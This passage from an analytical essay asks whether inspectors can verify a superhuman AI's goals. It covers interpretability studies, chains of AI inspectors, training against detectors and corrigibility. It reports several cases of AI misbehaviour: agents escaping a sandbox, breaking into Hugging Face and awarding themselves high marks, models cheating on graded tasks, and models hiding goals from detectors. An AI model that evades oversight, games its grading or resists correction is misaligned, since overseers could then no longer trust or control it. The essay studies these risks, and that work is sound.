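4. They removed candidates that they could reconstruct from the patterns in human games as well as from those in AlphaZero's games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 in 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The researchers turned some of the candidates that passed into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each player first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

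| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are based on only 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, whose improvement was a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would not often produce a gain that large. But Schut and colleagues do not report a comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test.

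The players' comments suggest that they learned something real. In one opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king, and in one line this made a queen sacrifice work four moves later. After studying the calculation, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn helped. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and solved two of four new ones afterward.

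The players did not learn some other concepts. One involved prioritizing space over winning back lost pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect old habits were the reason.

The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, but weaker evidence that inspectors could learn whatever they needed to. It tested only concepts that another network had already learned. Some of the discarded candidates may have been useless or already familiar, so 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people could never learn. The method could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and the players were among the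 best in the world at a game with a clear standard of success.

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, deliberately avoiding the need for a shared vocabulary. Their test measured whether the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero. An inspector trying to rule out a harmful plan would also have to say what a concept means and when the system will use it, including in situations unlike the examples.

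### Reasoning that nobody can follow

The most general argument that people cannot fully understand a superhuman system comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

His example is a neural network that uses 100 facts about a person to decide whether to give them a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result. A description that includes all 100 facts and all the network's weights is accurate, but it just copies the network and explains nothing.

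He supports this with a result about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He reasons that since a computer can encode any decision as a string of digits, some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the full calculation.

The result about strings is correct, but it is little help in identifying which decisions are hard to explain. Most strings of random digits cannot be shortened much, yet ordinary English text compresses to less than half its size because it is full of regularities. Trained networks have regularities too. Gross and colleagues used them to make a proof about small networks millions of times shorter, though the shorter proof gave a weaker guarantee. Yampolskiy describes this kind of trade-off, but the shorter account was still accurate enough to be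 useful.

He also sets a standard that inspectors may not need to meet. Suppose the mortgage system multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses the applicant's nationality. The auditor can check whether the weight on nationality is zero and ignore the other 99. This is harder in a network with many layers, because the network could infer nationality from a name and an address. The auditor still only has to trace one influence through the network and can leave most of the decision unexplained.

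Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of human minds. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. He thinks it might be harder for a superintelligence to explain some of its decisions to the cleverest person alive than for a person to explain quantum physics to a small child. This argument is more persuasive than the one from compression, but people can work beyond the limits of their memory by writing things down, dividing a problem among thousands of specialists, and using computers. These methods help with a long argument that breaks into manageable pieces, but would not help with one whose pieces make sense only when someone considers them all at once. Nobody knows how much of a superhuman system's reasoning would be of the second kind.

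The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that engineers design how an AI learns rather than how it behaves. He added that what it learns is "extremely complex and opaque", which makes hidden intentions and deception difficult to detect and rule out. His doubt is about present methods and does not imply that understanding is impossible.

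Bengio's proposed solution, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, is to build a different kind of system. It would generate many possible theories that fit the evidence, estimate how probable each one is, and reject any action that a plausible theory predicts would cause serious harm. Developers would train it to produce theories that someone could convert into ordinary language and back with as little loss as possible, rather than try to interpret its activations. Where a whole theory was too complicated to put into words, they would at least try to make its concepts understandable, even if the relationships between them were not.

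The design would also favour familiar concepts, because it favours theories with short descriptions. A published theory needs only a reference, while a new one has to define its terms. Inspectors would therefore have fewer alien concepts to deal with.

The readable theories would still come from a large neural network that nobody had interpreted. Bengio worries most that this network might give almost no probability to a true theory that predicts a catastrophe. He argues that if the network has learned the scientific literature well enough, it could miss only theories that people have also missed. But a superhuman system's most surprising effects on the world might well depend on those theories. His proposal also offers no way to inspect a system that developers have already trained by ordinary methods.

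### Checking an answer and finding one

Students learn proofs that they could not have discovered, and anyone can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them. Inspectors might similarly be able to check conclusions about a system even if they could not have reached those conclusions themselves. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but replies that both could require more intelligence than any person has.

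Learning a concept can take far less training than discovering it, at least for neural networks. Schut and colleagues used selected examples to teach AlphaZero's concepts to an earlier version of the network. After 50 rounds of training, that version reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play. Christiano and colleagues hope for something similar when translating a system's concepts into human ones. The correct correspondence might be very hard to work out but obviously right once someone saw it. They are not satisfied with this hope, because they cannot yet say how people would recognise a correct translation.

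How much easier checking is depends on the claim. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. To confirm this, a checker must consider every reply the opponent could make. With only three replies to each of the first 11 moves, there would be 177,147 lines of play. A simple program could check them all in a moment, but doing so by hand would be tedious. There is no such proof that a quiet move like AlphaZero's bishop retreat is the best available, so the grandmasters had to rely on judgement.

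Claims about dangerous goals also differ in how easily inspectors can check them. If someone says that a certain group of neurons makes the grid system cut off a hospital when demand is high, inspectors can switch off those neurons in a simulation and see what happens. The claim that the system has no harmful goal gives them no single part to test, so they again need a complete catalogue.

Inspectors may only need to understand what a system is trying to achieve. All four grandmasters knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, even when they couldn't see why it made a particular move. People can often know what an expert wants without following the expert's reasoning, and Yampolskiy's standard of complete explanation does not apply to that kind of knowledge.

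This reply is right about AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's designers chose its goal, and the rules of chess prevent it from pursuing that goal in ways that affect anything outside the game. Schut and colleagues point out that plans also contain smaller goals, such as capturing a piece or controlling part of the board. The grid system's plans could include taking control of a neighbouring grid. An inspector who knew only that the system's goal was to match supply to demand would not know about this smaller goal, and what it might lead to is a separate question.

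The SmartVault example suggests a middle course between understanding everything and understanding only the final goal. The vault's owners could reject the plan without knowing how the thief fooled the camera, as long as they had a reliable answer to whether the diamond would still be there. Inspectors of the grid system could ask whether the hospital would keep its power and whether the operators could still switch the system off. Christiano and colleagues regard such questions about the world as easier than questions about what an AI is "trying" to do. The inspectors would still have to think of the right questions, and they would need a reporter that translated what the system knew into answers.

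### Asking other AI systems to do the reading

People may have to rely on AI inspectors, both to examine a system's billions of parts and to make sense of ideas that no person could follow. An inspector that misreads a dangerous system, or shares its aims, could approve it, so people would need a reason to trust the inspector. Several reasons are possible, and some are stronger than others.

The strongest reason to trust an AI inspector would be that people understood it completely. But the trained network that ARC understands fully has 10 parameters, while a language model that can label features has billions. Nobody can verify a useful inspector this way today.

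A second possible reason to trust the inspector is a good record on cases where people know the answer. The SmartVault's owners had this kind of evidence about their reporter. It supports trust on similar cases, but it cannot show that the inspector will report correctly on ideas that people do not understand.

People might also trust an inspector because it is too weak to deceive them. Anthropic made this argument about Mythos Preview, which seemed too poor at keeping secrets to avoid detection everywhere. This is probably the best reason to trust present models as inspectors. But an inspector that weak may also be too weak to understand a superhuman system. Running 10,000 copies of it would make the reading faster, but all the copies would lack the same concepts.

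One response is to build a chain. People check a weak inspector, which checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the superhuman system, so no inspector has to understand a system far more capable than itself. Suppose the chain has ten links, each with a 1% chance that the inspector wrongly approves a dangerous successor. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%. To keep that chance below one in a million, each link's error rate would have to be about one in 10 million.

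Whether more links make a chain safer depends on how quickly errors fall as the steps get smaller. Suppose one large step would fail 20% of the time. If making the step ten times smaller makes failure ten times less likely, ten small steps fail about 18% of the time, which is barely better than one large step. If it makes failure 100 times less likely, the ten steps fail about 2% of the time. But if every link also has some fixed chance of error, however small the step, adding links eventually makes the chain less safe. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how reliably one AI system can inspect a slightly more capable one.

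Errors in a chain also affect later inspections. If the third inspector is secretly hostile, it can approve a hostile fourth, and every approval after that is worthless. Errors would be correlated if developers trained all the inspectors on similar data. All ten could then share a blind spot, and each new approval would look like fresh confirmation.

The chain of inspectors has to start with one that people have checked themselves. If they think there is a 5% chance that this first inspector is untrustworthy, the later inspectors cannot reduce that doubt, because all their approvals depend on the first. Anthropic's own audits missed one of the four models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, so a 5% doubt is not excessive.

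Findings also have to be passed back down the chain to people. Yampolskiy argues that passing an explanation to another AI doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation will either be inaccurate or make sense only to systems that represent things in the same way. A chain of gradual simplifications might avoid this, but each one can lose something. If each inspector's report kept 95% of what mattered in the report above it, about 60% would be left after ten links, and people would have no obvious way to tell what was missing.

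People may sometimes be able to check an AI inspector's findings without trusting it. An inspector that claims to have found a harmful plan can say which activations to change and what the system will then do, and people can run the experiment. A hostile inspector could still hide other plans, but it could not easily invent one that passed this test. A claim that no harmful plan exists could be checked without trust if it came with a mathematical proof. An untrusted AI could write the explanation on which the proof depends, and a short program that people understood could check every step, so nobody would have to understand the explanation itself. People would still have to state exactly what the proof should rule out, and Gross and colleagues have so far made such proofs work only for very small networks.

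## What knowing a system's goals would leave unsettled

The last of the five claims is that a system with the goals the inspectors have found will act safely and continue to do so. Suppose the inspectors of the power-grid system have established the other four. They know that its only goal is to match electricity supply to demand, and they understand what they have read. But their finding covers one network on one date. They still don't know what the network will be like next year, or what its goal will lead it to do.

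### How long the verdict lasts

If the operators let the system keep learning from each day's demand, its weights change every day, and after a year the network running the grid is no longer the one the inspectors examined. Most small updates probably don't affect its goals, but the inspectors showed only that the original network contained no harmful goal. If they understood that network well, they might need to examine only the parts that had changed and whatever those parts affect.

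A system that keeps notes from one task to the next can also change while its weights stay the same. How much this matters depends on what the inspectors showed. If they showed that no feature takes part in deliberate harm, which is the kind of claim Olah hopes for, their conclusion still holds, because the notes are just another input. If they read the goal from activations on a sample of tasks, months of notes could put the network into states that the sample did not include. Anthropic's audits missed a case of this kind, a model that inserted flaws only after several sessions with the same memory file. Operators could erase the notes regularly, but this would make the system less useful.

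New situations raise a different problem. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains it through human evolution in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Someone watching early humans could have thought that people cared about reproducing, or that they cared about things like sweet food and sex, which happened to lead to reproduction at the time. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more children, so no amount of watching could have shown which was true until people invented birth control.

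Soares is criticising behavioural evidence, and a correct reading of the system's goals would answer him by showing which theory was true. But a correct reading can go out of date. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some thoughts may occur to a system only once it is very capable. For example, a system has no reason to seriously consider replacing its operators until it expects to succeed. He also expects that if a system's abilities grew quickly, many of the properties that had kept it safe would fail at about the same time. He compares this to humans, who developed technology, including contraception, in one burst at the end of a very long history.

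Evolution is a single example, and Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that training a network may not resemble it. A more specific difference is that developers can stop a training run at any point and inspect the network, while nothing could inspect early humans' motives as their abilities grew. If the tools are as good as this section supposes, developers who inspect the network often enough need not be surprised by the kinds of changes that went undetected in human evolution.

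Showing that one network has harmless goals also does not show that a group of them will be safe together. Suppose fifty copies of the grid system run fifty neighbouring regions, and the inspectors have correctly found that each copy has the harmless goal of balancing power in its own region. On a cold evening, all fifty plan to import the same spare power, which can reach only a few of them, and blackouts spread.

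AI systems have already acted together in a way nobody intended. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment in July 2026 got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably act as a single agent even if people had set them against each other. If so, inspectors would have to ask what the group would do as well as what each system wants.

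Knowing that a system has good goals would not settle whether its successors are safe. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued that systems which design and train their own successors could speed up progress rapidly, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This has partly begun. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. If an inspected system with good goals helped to build the next one, that would be some reason for confidence, but the system could try to build a safe successor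 and fail, as its own developers could.

The inspection method may not work on the successor either. Reed (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

### What inspecting again could repair

Inspecting the system again after each update would catch most harmful changes to its goals, but it would take ongoing work. Suppose the grid system updates 1,000 times a year and each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a harmful goal. The chance that at least one update does so in a year is about 10%. If inspectors check every update and miss one harmful goal in ten, the chance that one gets past them falls to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, and the last one depends on the miss rate staying the same as the system becomes more capable.

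The timing of inspections matters as much as the miss rate. If inspectors check once a month, a system with a harmful goal could do damage for up to a month before anyone looks. The operators can avoid this by keeping each new version out of use until it passes, which means running the grid on an older version. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has similarly suggested that AI companies be allowed to use a model internally only if it finished training at least six months earlier. He wants to slow down AI systems that improve AI systems, but the delay would also give inspectors six months to work.

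People inspecting the system would need time, since Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow. AI systems would then have to do much of the checking, which raises the problem of whether to trust them. Inspecting again would also not help after a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive a mistake to learn from it.

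### Training against a detector

Developers who find a harmful goal will want to train it out. Yudkowsky objects that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". As in the earlier example of gold coins, a system can avoid detection either by losing its bad thoughts or by having ones the detector misses. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training will produce some mixture of the two.

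In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the detector flagged 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones. Suppose developers now train every flagged system until the detector no longer flags it. The 45 safe systems stay safe. Of the 95 dangerous ones, suppose 75 lose their harmful goal and 20 keep it in a form that the detector does not register. All 1,000 systems now pass, including these 20 and the 5 dangerous ones the detector originally missed, so its miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%.

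This training reduced the share of dangerous systems from 10% to 2.5%. But a regulator who still relied on the old miss rate of 5% would put the danger after a clean scan at about 0.6%, roughly a quarter of the true figure. The 5% described dangerous systems that nobody had trained against the detector. Training has since removed most of the kind that the detector catches, and the detector now misses 100% of the dangerous systems that remain, so scanning them with it again would reveal nothing. The split between 75 and 20 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any harmful goal.

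There is evidence for both halves of Yudkowsky's mixture. Christiano said in his lectures that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In a paper published on 5 November 2026, however, Goodfire used probes during training to reward models for solving tasks in the right way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes one of its experiments, in which researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file of the answers and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded success so strongly that the models learned to look almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising them with a probe's signal sharply reduced this cheating.

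The result is encouraging, but Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Researchers can also see without the probe whether a model opens a file, so they can tell whether the cheating has really stopped. With a hidden goal, the detector may be the only evidence, and after training against it, nobody could tell a system that had lost the goal from one that still had it but that the detector missed.

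The usual reply is to keep the detector out of training and use it only as a check. Amodei asked for this, and Anthropic did it when monitoring Mythos Preview's activations. Other researchers treat a model's written reasoning the same way. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the speaker explains that the team's reinforcement learning rewarded only the model's actions and ignored its reasoning, to avoid teaching it to trick whatever was grading the reasoning. The separation was incomplete, because an earlier step trained the model on examples of good reasoning. Evans warns, in slides for another series of Hinton Lectures, that developers who reward the visible thinking teach the AI to conceal things, while those who reward only the answers may find that its thinking drifts into a strange dialect.

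The reply is sound but incomplete, because much depends on what developers do when a system fails the check. If they discard the system and start again without using the detector's findings, the old miss rate still applies, and about 0.6% of the systems that pass will be dangerous however many attempts they make. If they adjust the system and scan it again, they are training against the detector by hand, which is slower. Starting again can mean repeating an entire training run, so companies will be tempted to adjust the system instead. They could train against one detector and keep another for the check, but if both rely on the same features, training against the first would make the second less reliable.

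Even a detector kept out of training could miss some flaws, since cryptographic theory allows for ones that no efficient inspection of a program can find.

### From a harmless goal to a harmful outcome

Soares separates the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers chose from the problem of choosing a goal that would still be safe if the AI pursued it extremely hard. Inspectors who have read a system's goals can tell whether the first problem was solved, but the second is still open.

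Christiano thinks current training produces models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He is describing a pattern in behaviour, not a goal that anyone has read from a network. Apollo Research has found evidence that fits his view. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, researchers changed a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences, then reversed those beliefs, and the model's behaviour shifted each time.

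Wanting high scores can look harmless, even useful, in familiar settings and still lead to something like the July attack on Hugging Face. The best way to score well on a programming task is usually to write a good program. But in Christiano's account, reported in El Diario de Sonora, the agents discovered that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks and that the evaluators would penalise them for it if they found out. They broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how they were being scored. In less than a week, they controlled parts of OpenAI's own internal systems and were awarding themselves high marks. Christiano said this would have sounded like wild science fiction to him the summer before. An inspector who had correctly identified the agents' goal in June would still have had to foresee all of that to recognise the danger.

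Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that a system that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive, if it is confident that it can, to secure complete control over that reward, which means preventing people from interfering. In this argument, the incentive exists from the start but does not affect behaviour until the system has the opportunity to act on it.

It is less clear that such an incident would keep escalating. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suggests that many people doubt it could grow until nobody could recover from it. In the milder outcomes he lists, the AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time. Knowing the system's goal would help predict which outcome to expect, because a system that wants a high mark on this test behaves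 differently from one that wants high marks forever. But inspectors would have to identify the goal precisely enough to tell these two apart.

Yudkowsky argues that people could not predict the outcome even if they knew the system's goals. A superhuman system considers options that people do not think of, and its actions take effect in a world that people only partly understand. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could follow every part of the drawing and still not know why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they have never heard of. Inspectors of the grid system could have the same trouble with a plan to keep demand steady. Demand is easiest to match when it never changes, and a system with enough influence over prices, factories and the news might find ways to keep it constant.

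Yudkowsky says that an AI whose actions people could fully predict in some field would be much weaker than people in that field. This seems too strong for some tasks. A mathematical proof, for example, can be too hard for anyone to discover and still have few effects on the world beyond what people do with it. He answers that tasks with such limited effects would not be powerful enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. But that answer is about what people need AI to do, so it doesn't affect whether inspectors could approve a system for a narrower use.

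### A system that accepts correction

Perhaps inspectors don't need to predict outcomes if they can show that the system will let people correct it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators stop it, change its goals or undo what it has done, even if that prevents it from achieving its current goals. If a corrigible system running a power grid kept demand steady by manipulating prices, inspectors would not need to have foreseen this, because the operators would notice and the system would stop when told to.

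In an older interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large part of what AI could do for them. Approving it is much less risky if the system reliably accepts correction.

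It also gives inspectors a specific disposition to look for in the network. They could test it by altering the activations involved and seeing whether the system still accepted correction. Finding and testing a disposition that is present is easier than showing that the network contains no harmful goal.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a system is feasible. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. He says MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. He compares training a capable system to accept correction to training one that has mastered arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce this answer on the problems it covers, but he expects the exception to fail on unfamiliar ones because it conflicts with everything else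 the system has learned.

The analogy may exaggerate the conflict. A wrong sum contradicts the rest of arithmetic, but a system could consistently want both to balance the grid and to leave the last word to its operators, as many employees do. The analogy is right, though, that the disposition has to hold in situations unlike the training. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, strengthening a pattern for calm made Claude more likely to accept being crippled, so its acceptance depended on its state. Inspectors would have to show that the system would accept correction in every state its work could put it in, including those in which it could easily refuse.

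A system's willingness to accept correction also helps only if people notice a problem in time to fix it. Christiano warns that AI systems that saw people as an obstacle would prefer them to be distracted and the tools people rely on to be compromised. A truly corrigible system would keep its operators informed. But even an honest system can do irreversible damage. If it causes a hospital to lose power for an hour, stopping it afterwards does not help the patients who died. So the operators would still have to predict which actions could not be undone and require the system to ask before taking them.

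Other remedies limit what the system attempts, and Cohen lists three. A pessimistic system assumes the worst about actions whose results it can't predict, an imitative one does only what a person might do, and a myopic one pursues only near-term reward. With any of these, a reading of the system's goals would better predict its behaviour. But Cohen says all three seem to make the system less capable, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them unless countries agree on limits.

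### What to do about a bad goal

Suppose instead that the inspectors find the grid system intends to seize the neighbouring grid. Yudkowsky points out that they could know this without knowing how to build a system that has no such plan. Soares makes the same complaint about current models, whose developers can see when a model behaves badly but have little ability to replace it with one that behaves well. He says that when a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, which largely didn't work.

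This is probably too bleak about less serious faults. Goodfire's experiment used a reading of the network to change its behaviour, at least in small models. Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the week after the lectures, he says he expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations. But he gives each existing method, taken alone, at most a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the period of rapid progress.

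Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to correct a system's unsafe goals. In an August 2026 debate (transcribed by gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not make superhuman AI safe, and Irving indicated strong disagreement. But Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook of simple, reliable methods from a hundred years in the future. Mature interpretability might help people write such a textbook, because developers would learn faster if they could see how each change to training affected a system's goals, rather than only its behaviour.

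Developers can stop using a system without knowing how to repair it. If the inspectors find the plan to seize the neighbouring grid, the operators can switch the system off and run the grid as they did before. This is the best reason to want detection even without repair. A detector that often misses dangerous systems can still justify stopping when it does find one, provided its false alarms are rare enough for people to believe it.

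Yudkowsky replies that if one company refuses to run a dangerous system, another will build one within a couple of years, so the first company has gained only some time. There is also evidence that companies do not always stop for long. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training project after finding that a new model, Astra, was alarmingly good at hacking, but later released the model even though tests could not show whether it was safe. That finding concerned Astra's abilities rather than its goals, so the case doesn't directly test how a company would respond to finding that a model planned to harm people.

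Christiano thinks that stopping in the middle of rapid progress would have serious drawbacks. If a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it, and the company would then be racing a rival who was even less careful. He therefore wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research. Mowshowitz agrees that theft is a serious problem, but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up on their own while the leading companies pause.

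Internal evidence could make it easier to persuade others to stop too, because a rival company or a government could repeat the experiments that exposed the plan. Wiblin thinks governments will probably not slow AI development meaningfully without another warning at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. A documented plan to harm people might serve as that warning before anyone was hurt, though governments may take a plan less seriously than an actual attack.
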